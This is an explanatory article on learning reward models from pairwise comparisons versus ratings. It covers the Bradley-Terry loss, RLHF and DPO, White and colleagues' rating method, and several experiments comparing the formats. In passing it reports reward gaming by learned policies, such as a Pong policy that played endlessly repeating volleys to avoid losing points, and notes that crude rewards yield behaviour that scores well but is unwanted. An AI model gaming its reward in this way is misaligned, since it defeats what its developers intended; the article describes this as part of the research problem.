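# Limits of pairwise preference queries in reward learning

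## How a reward is learned from pairwise comparisons

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers from people's judgements what it should aim for. These judgements are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options, such as two clips of a walking robot or two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. The program uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each behaviour or answer a number, so that the options people preferred score higher. It then trains a policy, the rule it uses to choose what to do or say, to score well on the reward model.

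The method grew out of reinforcement learning, where a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more of it. A video game provides this reward as points, but most tasks people want done have no score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) list the lack of suitable reward functions as one of the obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real problems. They attribute this lack partly to users who understand their goal only implicitly, and so can recognize a good result but can't write down a rule for identifying one.

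*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the method up to modern neural networks, gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct it. A crude substitute often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what people wanted. People could demonstrate the task instead, but not if they cannot perform it themselves, for instance with a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human one. A person could also watch the learner and give the reward directly, but such learners need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to judge. The reward model therefore scores everything the learner does, and the person judges less than 1% of it.

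### The loop

Christiano and colleagues run two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and both keep changing as the learning goes on. One turn of the loop looks like this:

1. The policy acts in a simulator or a game, which yields a stock of recorded behaviour.
2. The program cuts segments out of the recording, clips of one to two seconds, and shows a person two of them.
3. The person picks the better segment, or answers that the two are equally good, or that they cannot compare them.
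4. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons it has collected so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The changed policy behaves differently, and its new behaviour supplies the next pairs.

An "equally good" answer counts half for each segment, and the program discards a "cannot compare" answer. In most of the experiments, the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds to answer an average query. The first clips they saw came from an untrained policy, so they began by comparing clips of more or less random movement. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. They had no obvious way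 to write a reward for this behaviour by hand.

Methods differ in how they choose which pairs to show a person. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once (usually three), drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this crude, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) match each new piece of behaviour with randomly drawn earlier ones. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) compute which questions should give the most information about the person's reward function.

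The fifth step is important. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) distinguishes an online setting, where people judge new behaviour as the policy learns, from an offline one, where the reward model learns from a fixed dataset. When Christiano and colleagues took all their comparisons from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre results. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence.

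### From choices to numbers

A person's answer is a choice and the reward model needs a number. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about how choices depend on hidden scores. It holds that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

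Here $r(A)$ is the reward of option A, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If A is a clip of behaviour, $r(A)$ is the sum of the rewards the model predicts for each moment in the clip.

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. It then predicts that a person will choose A with probability $\sigma(2 - 1) = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Equal rewards would give 0.50, a difference of 2 would give 0.88, and a difference of 5 would give 0.99. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

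Fitting runs in the opposite direction, from observed choices back to rewards. Write $w$ for the option the person chose and $l$ for the one they rejected. The program adjusts the reward model to make the following sum, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible over all the comparisons in the dataset $D$:

$$L = -\sum_{(w,\,l) \in D} \log \sigma\big(r(w) - r(l)\big)$$

Each term is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the choice the person made. In the example, if the person picks A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If they pick B, which the model gave only a 27% chance, the loss is about 1.31. The correction to the reward difference is also larger when the model considered the choice less likely. It is proportional to 0.27 if the person picks A and to 0.73 if they pick B. After thousands of these corrections, the rewards settle at values where the predicted probabilities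 best fit the choices.

Tired contractors make mistakes even when the gap in reward is large, but the plain formula predicts that errors vanish as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps predictions at 0.95.

The formula depends only on the difference between rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1, or −5 and −6. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale, so researchers set it by convention. Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards so that they average zero.

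### The same loop with a language model

For a language model, the two options are answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each whole answer a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the loop to summaries of Reddit posts. People chose between two summaries of a post, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to score well on it. The team collected comparisons in large batches, retrained on all the accumulated data between batches, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

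*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended this from summaries to a wide range of instructions. The team built InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. The team fitted the reward model to these pairs with the loss above. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

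Two things differ from the robot case. One is a penalty for drift. If $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_0$ the model it started from, the policy maximises

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, where $\beta$ sets how dear it is to make an answer much likelier than the starting model did. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model has had practice. The other difference is that the loop turns less often. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the comparison and training steps indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only learned by imitation, before any reinforcement learning.

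Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that, at the optimum of this penalised objective, an answer's reward equals $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage.

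Almost everyone who trains language models on preferences uses pairwise rankings reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", according to Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

### Order, strength and absolute quality

A person might know which of two options is better, how much better it is (preference strength), and how good each option is against a fixed standard, whatever it is compared with (absolute quality). These are easy to confuse. Suppose a strict judge marks the robot cook's eggs out of ten, giving one pair of plates 9 and 8, another 9 and 2, and another 2 and 1. The first plate is better in each pair, so someone asked only "which is better?" gives the same answer to all three. But the preference is much stronger for 9 against 2 than for the other two pairs. Those two differ in absolute quality, since both plates are fit to serve at 9 and 8, and neither is at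 2 and 1.

Ordinal feedback gives only the order of options, and a plain pairwise comparison is the standard case. Cardinal feedback gives sizes, such as how much better one option is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, require that a cardinal improvement of 5 be worth exactly five improvements of 1. They meet this requirement by asking people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. The amount measures the strength of a preference but not the absolute quality of either answer, because a person might pay a lot to replace a terrible answer with a merely bad one.

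A rating is a label such as "bad" or "good" that a person gives to one option on its own. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), people rate single segments using two or more classes; a five-class scale might run from "very bad" to "very good". Ratings indicate absolute quality coarsely, and they do not record the order of two segments in the same class. They are also not strictly cardinal, since, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, one out of five is not meaningfully five times less good than five out of five.

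Lambert describes comparison scales that run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". These scales record order and a rough strength of preference but no absolute quality, and most of that extra detail is lost when developers reduce the answers to chosen and rejected. The Bradley-Terry model can still estimate the size of each difference in reward without anyone stating how strong their preference is. It infers the size from how consistently people choose, on the assumption that their choices split more evenly when two options are closer in reward.

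White and colleagues offer ratings as an alternative to pairwise comparisons. They write that each comparison provides only a single bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, so a learner may need a great many comparisons. A comparison also gives no information about absolute quality, and a person faced with two poor options cannot answer "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" Without that information, they argue, the learner may more easily get trapped in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists further away.

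## The case against pairwise queries

White and colleagues set out their objections to pairwise comparisons in one paragraph of their introduction, just after granting that people find it easy to say which of two options they prefer. In their order, the objections are:

1. Each comparison supplies a single bit, which can make learning inefficient.
2. The answer is binary, so it does not indicate preference strength.
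3. The question is relative, so the answer cannot directly show absolute quality.
4. As a result, a learner "may be more easily trapped in a local optimum", and it cannot know how close it has come to what the user wants.
5. Many methods accept only strict preferences, so they waste any pair that is too close to call. Some do accept a tie, but a tie between two good segments looks the same as a tie between two poor ones.

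Some of this is true by definition. The answer to a question with two options can carry at most one bit, and "A is better" doesn't specify how much better A is or by what standard. The claim that pairwise queries are inefficient is an inference, which White and colleagues hedge with "can". The number of comparisons a learner needs also depends on other factors, such as which pairs the program shows.

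The claim about local optima matters most in practice and has the least support. White and colleagues hedge it twice ("may", "more easily") and offer no derivation, example or citation for it. They state without hedging that the learner cannot know how near it is to the goal, but this is also an inference, drawn from what a single answer leaves out and applied to a learner with thousands of answers. Elsewhere they allow that carefully selected pairs can reveal global information in some domains. The complaint about wasted pairs applies only to particular methods. Christiano and colleagues avoid the waste by splitting ties evenly between the two options, but the ambiguity remains.

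White and colleagues also concede that both kinds of feedback suffer if the learner never produces a good segment. This limits how much ratings could help a learner stuck in a local optimum, since a learner whose attempts are all rated "bad" still has to find something better by itself. White and colleagues suggest that a person could encourage exploration by deliberately giving high ratings to segments that contain rare states, but they did not try this in their experiments.

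Two later papers also criticize pairwise comparisons, and both propose collecting more than a rating. Whitfill and Slocum want to collect preference strength, because a comparison records fixing a critical safety flaw and polishing some wording equally, as one win each. *Feedback Descent* (2025) pairs each comparison with a written explanation of why the winner is better and how to improve it.

### Rating one segment at a time

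To learn from ratings, White and colleagues need a way to connect a label such as "ok" with a segment's predicted return, $\hat R(\sigma)$, which can be any number. The return is again a sum of predicted rewards, but with later rewards discounted.

The program starts by rescaling the returns. If $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest returns in the set $X$ of rated segments, each return becomes a number between 0 and 1:

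$$\tilde R(\sigma) = \frac{\hat R(\sigma) - m}{M - m}$$

Next the program places boundaries between the classes so that each class holds as many segments as the person assigned to it. Suppose someone has rated six segments and called three bad, two ok and one good, and their rescaled returns are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The boundary between "bad" and "ok" must leave three segments below it, so the program puts it halfway between 0.3 and 0.5, at 0.4. The boundary between "ok" and "good" goes at 0.9. Only the counts have to match at this point, so the segment at 0.5 falls in the "ok" range whether or not the person called it ok.

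The program then computes the probability that the person gives segment $\sigma$ the label $i$. If class $i$ runs from $B_i$ to $B_{i+1}$, this is

$$Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_i)(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_j)(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only for the class whose range contains the return, so that class gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ reflects how consistently people are expected to label. With $k = 30$, the segment at 0.5 has a 94% chance of being labelled "ok", a 6% chance of "bad" and a less than 0.1% chance of "good". With $k = 1$, the chances are 37%, 34% and 29%.

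Fitting works as it does for comparisons. The program adjusts the reward model to minimise

$$L = -\sum_{\sigma \in X} \log Q_\sigma(c_\sigma)$$

where $c_\sigma$ is the label the person gave. For the segment at 0.5, with $k = 30$, an "ok" costs about 0.07, a "bad" 2.8 and a "good" 7.3.

The rescaling weakens part of the argument for ratings. If the reward model adds 100 to every predicted return, the rescaled values and the loss stay the same, so this reward model has no fixed zero either. The label "bad" affects it only by ranking a segment below those with better labels, so if a person calls every segment bad, the labels don't rank any segment above another. A developer could still count the labels to see how far training has got, which plain comparisons don't allow.

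### Simulated teachers

White and colleagues first compared the two methods using a program that stood in for the person and had access to the true reward. The program always picked the segment with the higher total reward in a comparison, and it rated a segment by which of several equal bands its total fell into. The learner had to control one of two simulated bodies, Walker (1,000 questions) or Quadruped (2,000 questions). Both methods chose questions about segments on which several reward models disagreed, and each ran ten times.

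On Walker, results improved with more rating classes, and ratings with five and six classes beat comparisons. On Quadruped, results got worse with more classes, and ratings with two and three classes beat comparisons. White and colleagues report no number of classes that beat comparisons on both tasks, so someone facing a new task would not know how many to use. They suggest that the evenly spaced bands may have suited Quadruped badly, and expect better-chosen bands to improve the results.

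These results don't support the one-bit complaint very well. A six-class rating can carry up to 2.6 bits, while a two-class rating, like a comparison, can carry at most one. If too little information per answer were the main problem, more classes should have helped in Quadruped too. Two-class ratings also beat comparisons there, which a higher limit on information cannot explain. The simulated teacher never makes mistakes, so the experiment leaves out the difficulty of comparing similar segments and of applying a scale consistently.

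In the test with real labels, one of the paper's authors rated segments of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, on scales of two to eight classes, with three runs for each scale. Scales of three to seven classes did better than scales of two or eight. White and colleagues attributed the decline at eight to the difficulty of attaching a clear meaning to so many labels.

### The user study

The main human evidence comes from 20 participants with no previous experience of the tasks. Seven worked on Cheetah, a simulated robot that had to run to the right as fast as possible, and seven on Swimmer, another simulated robot. Both tasks have a built-in score. The other six taught Hopper to do a backflip, for which no score exists. Participants first saw sample videos of desired and undesired behaviour. They then all used both pairwise queries and ratings, in random order, for 30 minutes each with a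 ten-minute break between. The ratings had only two classes.

Participants averaged 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, so each half hour yielded roughly 420 ratings or 260 comparisons. On Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, which White and colleagues attribute to pairs of very similar videos. But each comparison covers two segments, so participants judged about 17 segments a minute with comparisons and 14 with ratings.

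On Cheetah and Swimmer, the policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better, and improved quickly early on. With seven people per task, one participant can move the average a lot. On Cheetah, one person's ratings produced a final reward below −10, while nearly all the other runs ended above 20. White and colleagues suggest that some participants misunderstood the task, and they add a plot of the three best participants on each task, in which ratings consistently outperform comparisons. That plot is weak evidence because its participants were chosen by the outcome being measured, and a feedback method has to cope with poor results from untrained people.

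They also report that ratings beat comparisons when an expert gave the feedback. The expert was one of the authors and knew which method was which, and each method was run only once per task. For Hopper, they watched videos of the best policy from each method. Both policies had learned the backflip, and they thought the one trained on ratings was closer to what they wanted.

In the questionnaires, participants described comparisons as more demanding and difficult than ratings, and said comparisons left them more insecure and discouraged. They also felt they had done the task more successfully with ratings. They split evenly on which method they liked more. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

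Because the study gave both methods equal time, the ratings learner received about 60% more labels. A win for ratings could therefore come from the extra labels, the absolute meaning of ratings or less tired participants, and the study's design cannot distinguish these explanations. More information per answer cannot explain a win, because a two-class rating and a comparison each carry at most one bit.

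No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of local optima. The plots track reward over time, and a learner that improves slowly can produce the same low curve as one that is stuck. A direct test would start both methods from the same mediocre policy and record which escapes it.

White and colleagues name several limits of ratings. Some classes may receive far more segments than others, which harms reward learning. People's standards may drift as they tire. The method also isn't designed to distinguish segments within a class, so it may learn a less refined reward than it would from comparisons. They propose using ratings for fast early learning, then comparisons for refinement.

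### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Several later papers diagnose and try to repair the fragility of the original ratings method. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a work in progress from the original group, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) found that the method depends heavily on its settings. On Quadruped with six classes, changing $k$ alone moved the average score between 228 and 478. On Cheetah with two classes, a different activation function (the formula applied inside each unit of the reward network) raised the score from 130 to almost 300. They used synthetic ratings and did not test pairwise comparisons alongside them.

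Wu, White and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* that the original loss ignores the order of the classes, so it penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 1 and mistaking it for a 4 equally. This overstates the problem, because the probabilities come from positions on a single ordered scale. In the six-segment example above, the loss was larger for the label whose range lay further away. Their method also converts each rating into a target number for the reward model to predict. It beat the original on six tasks with ten runs each, again with synthetic ratings and no comparisons.

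*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also from this group, uses the labels to train the policy directly. It adds a term to the policy's loss that depends on how far current behaviour is from the behaviour in each class below the top one, with the most weight on the worst class. The label "very bad" therefore has a separate effect on the policy that the rescaling in the reward model cannot remove.

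Two independent groups tested ratings against pairwise comparisons. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected feedback from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that processes images and text, instead of from a person. The tasks included opening a drawer with a robot arm and following household instructions in a simulated kitchen. With equal numbers of queries and three runs per method, their improved ratings method had the highest success rate on six of seven tasks or task groups. The comparison method did equally well at opening the drawer but learned almost nothing in the kitchen, where it had about 75 comparisons for each of 20 tasks.

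Some of that gap may come from the model used as the judge. Luu and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models produced unfounded preferences between two segments of similar quality. The comparison method tries to avoid this by allowing "unsure" as an answer and discarding those pairs, which leaves fewer pairs for training than were queried.

The ratings method also needed changes before it worked well. Early in training nearly every segment is bad, so a batch may contain only one class, and the reward model drifts towards predicting that class for everything. Luu and colleagues note that this is less of a problem with comparisons, since each one contains a winner and a loser. They made every batch include all the classes, gave rare classes more weight and switched to a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, which helped most. On the two tasks where they varied the number of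 classes, four did worse than two or three.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* provides the most direct check on the original result and introduces a new ratings method, R4. A simulated teacher answered the same number of queries for each method on six control tasks, including versions of Walker and Quadruped. PEBBLE, SURF and QPA learn from comparisons. The table gives the average final return over five runs, where higher is better.

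| Task | Original ratings method | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 | 737 |
| Walker-stand | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 | 594 |
| Cheetah-run | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 | 748 |
| Quadruped-walk | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 | 501 |
| Quadruped-run | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 | 451 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 537 |

The original method beat PEBBLE on three tasks and lost on three. It beat all three comparison methods only on the two Quadruped tasks. The runs varied widely (the original method's standard deviation on Quadruped-walk was 339). The paper reports significance tests for R4's lead over each rival, but not for the differences between the original method and the comparison methods. The advantage that White and colleagues reported therefore reappears only on Quadruped. Results for the same method also differ greatly between laboratories.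 Rose and colleagues, using a different reinforcement learning algorithm, reported scores above 900 on Walker, compared with 77 on Walker-walk here.

R4 has a higher average than every comparison method on all six tasks, so a good ratings method can win clearly, at least in simulation. R4 draws one segment from each class, ranks them by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each segment's rank and its class number. This loss requires only that segments in a higher class get higher predicted returns, so it doesn't use absolute quality. Ratings are an efficient way to collect this ordering. If a person sorts 100 segments evenly into ten classes, the labels imply 4,500 ordered pairs, whereas 100 separate comparisons supply 100. The implied pairs overlap heavily, so they give less information than 4,500 independent answers, but collecting them takes half as many viewings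 as the 100 comparisons.

The simulation also favours ratings because its teacher is more exact than people are. On Walker-walk, the teacher sorted segments without error into 16 bands of return at first and 10 later. Labelling errors can hurt performance. When the researchers moved some labels to a neighbouring class on a pendulum task, the original method did about as badly with 10% of its labels altered as R4 did with 80%.

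*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* also includes a study with eight people, who chose their own scales of 4 to 12 classes. They often gave different ratings to segments with similar true returns. R4 still outperformed the original method on their labels, with an average final return of 1,410 against 724 on Hopper, and participants reported a low workload. However, the participants gave only ratings, and Luu and colleagues used no human judges, so neither independent study repeats White and colleagues' comparison with 20 participants.

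## The case for pairwise queries

A person who scores clips of a walking robot out of ten has to decide what a five looks like and apply the same standard to every clip. Bewley and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, write that this internal scale shifts over time and biases the scores. They add that people find relative judgements easier and make them with less variance.

People also have different standards. Suppose a generous judge would give two plates of eggs 9 and 8, and a harsh judge would give the same plates 6 and 5. If the harsh judge scores only the better plate and the generous judge scores only the worse one, the worse plate wins by 8 to 6. Either judge would have picked the better plate if asked to compare the two. A comparison can hold less information than a score, but defenders of pairwise queries argue that a larger share of that information is correct.

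### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue that scores are guaranteed to be at least as good as comparisons only if people compare two things by scoring each and checking which number is larger. In that case, anyone who has the scores can work out the order from them, and by the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data never adds information. The researchers tested their claim on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

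Each of the seven tasks went to 100 people, who randomly received a scoring or comparing version. In the scoring version, they typed a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the comparing version, they saw the same questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer. The researchers turned each person's scores into an order by comparing their answers to consecutive questions, counting a tie as half an error. Two tasks, rating product taglines and rating search results, had no true answers, so for those tasks "error" means how often people disagreed.

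Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) revised several of the results in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, and the table gives their later figures. The times are medians for a whole task.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
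| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Frequency of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring on six of the seven tasks and was faster on all seven. The exception on errors was the taglines, which people judged for originality, clarity and relevance. In the 2014 figures, comparing had the lower error rate there too, at 29% against 31%. Comparing had its clearest advantage on circles and piano notes, where scoring means putting a number on something people rarely measure. Many people who can't name a note's frequency can hear which of two notes is higher. The two formats were only a few points apart on the taglines and search results, which are closer to the judgments people make in reward learning.

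These tasks also used fine scoring scales, in some cases from 0 to 100. A two-class rating is much less demanding, which may be one reason White and colleagues found ratings faster than comparisons.

### When a cleaner answer beats a finer one

A correct score gives more information than a correct comparison, so comparisons can produce fewer errors per answer and still be less informative overall. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each format recovers the true qualities of a set of items under the Thurstone model, which is similar to the Bradley-Terry model but has noise that follows a bell curve.

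Let the $d$ items have true qualities that average zero and lie between $-B$ and $B$. A score is an item's quality plus random noise with standard deviation $s_{\text{score}}$. In a comparison, the person perceives the difference between two qualities plus noise with standard deviation $s_{\text{pair}}$, and reports only whether the result is positive.

With $n$ scores spread evenly over the items, each item gets $n/d$ of them. Averaging these leaves an expected squared error per item of

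$$E_{\text{score}} = s_{\text{score}}^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

For $n$ comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the researchers prove upper and lower bounds on the error of the best method in the worst case, provided $n$ is large enough:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\, s_{\text{pair}}^2\,\frac{d}{n} \;\le\; E_{\text{pair}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\, s_{\text{pair}}^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the probability that the better item wins multiplied by the probability that it loses, for the most unequal pair the model allows (one item at $B$ and the other at $-B$).

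Both errors are proportional to $d/n$, the number of items divided by the number of answers. If comparisons are the better choice with 10,000 answers, they are therefore still better with a million. The limit of one bit per comparison multiplies the error by a constant factor, and a large enough reduction in noise can make up for it. In 2015 Shah and colleagues proved that the error falls at the same rate for a wider family of models that includes Bradley-Terry.

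The bounds give a condition for choosing between the formats. Comparisons are sure to have the lower worst-case error if

$$\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\, s_{\text{pair}}^2 < s_{\text{score}}^2$$

and scores are sure to have it if $0.0008\,\kappa\, s_{\text{pair}}^2 > s_{\text{score}}^2$.

If $B = 1$ and $s_{\text{pair}} = 1$, the better item in the most unequal pair wins 97.7% of the time, so $\kappa = 0.977 \times 0.023 \approx 0.022$, and $5/\kappa^2$ is about 10,000. The theorem then guarantees that comparisons are better than scores only if $s_{\text{score}}$ exceeds 100, even though the true qualities only range from −1 to 1. It guarantees that scores are better only if $s_{\text{score}}$ is below 0.004. Almost any real task falls between these limits, where the theorem does not determine which is better.

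The 2015 simulations give a more useful figure for the factor that multiplies $d/n$, which stayed between 0 and 9 with the same $B$ and $s_{\text{pair}}$. If the factor is 9, comparisons have a lower error than scores once $s_{\text{score}}$ exceeds 3. For 10 items and 900 answers, the error per item is $9 \times 10/900 = 0.10$ with comparisons. Scores would give 0.18 with a noise of 4 and 0.04 with a noise of 2.

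Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers in each format on items whose true values are known, estimating the noise, and then choosing a format. This is sensible for distances between cities, but it is harder to do for a backflip or a chatbot's answer, which have no true value to check against.

They also ran both estimation methods on data from three of the Mechanical Turk tasks, repeatedly drawing five people from each group. Comparisons gave a lower squared error on distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores gave a slightly lower error on spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference is too small to mean much. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better on all three tasks.

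Two details weaken these results. In the distance task, the order recovered from scores had a rank correlation with the truth of only 0.085, which means about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. This matches the 46% reported in the 2014 paper but is hard to reconcile with the 20% error rate in the revised table. The 2014 analysis also rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1 before checking it against the truth. This supplied the zero point and unit that pairwise comparisons cannot provide, so the test measures the relative spacing of items but not their absolute quality.

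### What many comparisons add up to

A learner combines hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas White and colleagues' complaints are about a single query. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each gap in reward is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2. The learner can therefore predict, without asking about A and C, that people should prefer A to C 88% of the time.

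Chaining works only if the comparisons link the whole set. If a person compares Monday's five plates of eggs only with one another, and Tuesday's five only with one another, no number of answers will show which day's eggs were better. The pattern of links also affects accuracy. Shah and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of comparisons, the total squared error grows with the square of the number of items if people compare all pairs equally often, or compare one item with each of the others. If people compare each item only with its neighbours in a line, the error grows at least with the cube, because mistakes accumulate along the chain. Shah and colleagues tested five patterns with 140 people on each of three Mechanical Turk tasks. Comparing all pairs generally did best and the line did worst.

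A reward model goes further than chaining, since it learns which features of behaviour go with being preferred and can score clips that no one has compared. The experiments by Christiano and colleagues indicate how many comparisons this takes:

- **Simulated robots.** On eight tasks, 700 human comparisons per task were enough for the policies nearly to match ones trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher, they did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes the reward easier to follow.
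- **Atari games.** People made 5,500 comparisons per game, with mixed results. The policy learned a lot in most of the seven games, but in Qbert it never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro it beat the policy trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.
- **New behaviours.** A simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. The Hopper backflip took 900.

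If each of those 900 answers was only a choice between two clips, they carried at most 900 bits, about as much as 112 characters of plain text. The policy also learned from its own practice in the simulator, so the answers only had to indicate which attempts were closer to a backflip, not specify every movement. A policy can therefore learn something complicated in under an hour even if each answer carries at most one bit.

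The cost of human labour was also comparable to that of computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for the same Atari experiment cost about $25.

None of these runs had a matching run with human scores. The researchers say they chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks and the new behaviours. They base this on experience and report no measurement of it.

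*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* tested both comparisons and exact scores, using a simulated teacher that never made mistakes. The teacher either said which of two clips had the higher total reward or gave the exact total for a clip, which the reward model learned to predict. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though exact totals contain more information. The paper's likely explanation is that rewards varied widely in scale, which made the totals hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. Ratings with a few classes should avoid much of the problem of scale, so this result counts against raw scores more than against the rating method of White and colleagues.

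### Ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers

Language models allow a more direct test, because people can easily rate and compare the same pair of answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 people rated each answer from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the answers in each pair, with "equal" as an option. The researchers checked whether the ratings implied the same order as the comparisons.

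The two formats gave different results for 59% of pairs, usually because one produced a tie and the other a preference. They gave opposite winners in 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both had a winner. Bansal and colleagues found that people tended to see the answers in these disputed pairs as closer in quality.

The format may not explain all of this disagreement, because the two groups were different people, and people disagree even when they use the same format. On comparisons, a fourth annotator matched the combined verdict of three others only 63% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. In another test, annotators rated both answers side by side, and these ratings ordered the answers differently from the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. Both sets of labels were ratings, so the difference between giving a number and making a choice cannot explain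 that result. Seeing the two answers together may have changed what people paid attention to, or the labels may have been noisy.

The feedback format seems to matter for an AI judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both ratings and comparisons for about 42,000 pairs, and the two disagreed on 58% of them. They favored opposite winners in about 9%.

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on the AI's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each new prompt, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. When people compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca won 34% of the time without a reward model, 39% with the ratings model and 45% with the comparisons model. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings model produced a slightly larger gain, 5 percentage points against 4.3. Each reward model therefore looked better when people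 judged answers in the format it was trained on. The comparisons model had a much larger lead in its own format, but it also had more training data. Its 46,500 labels cost $600 to collect, while the ratings model's 24,600 cost $150.

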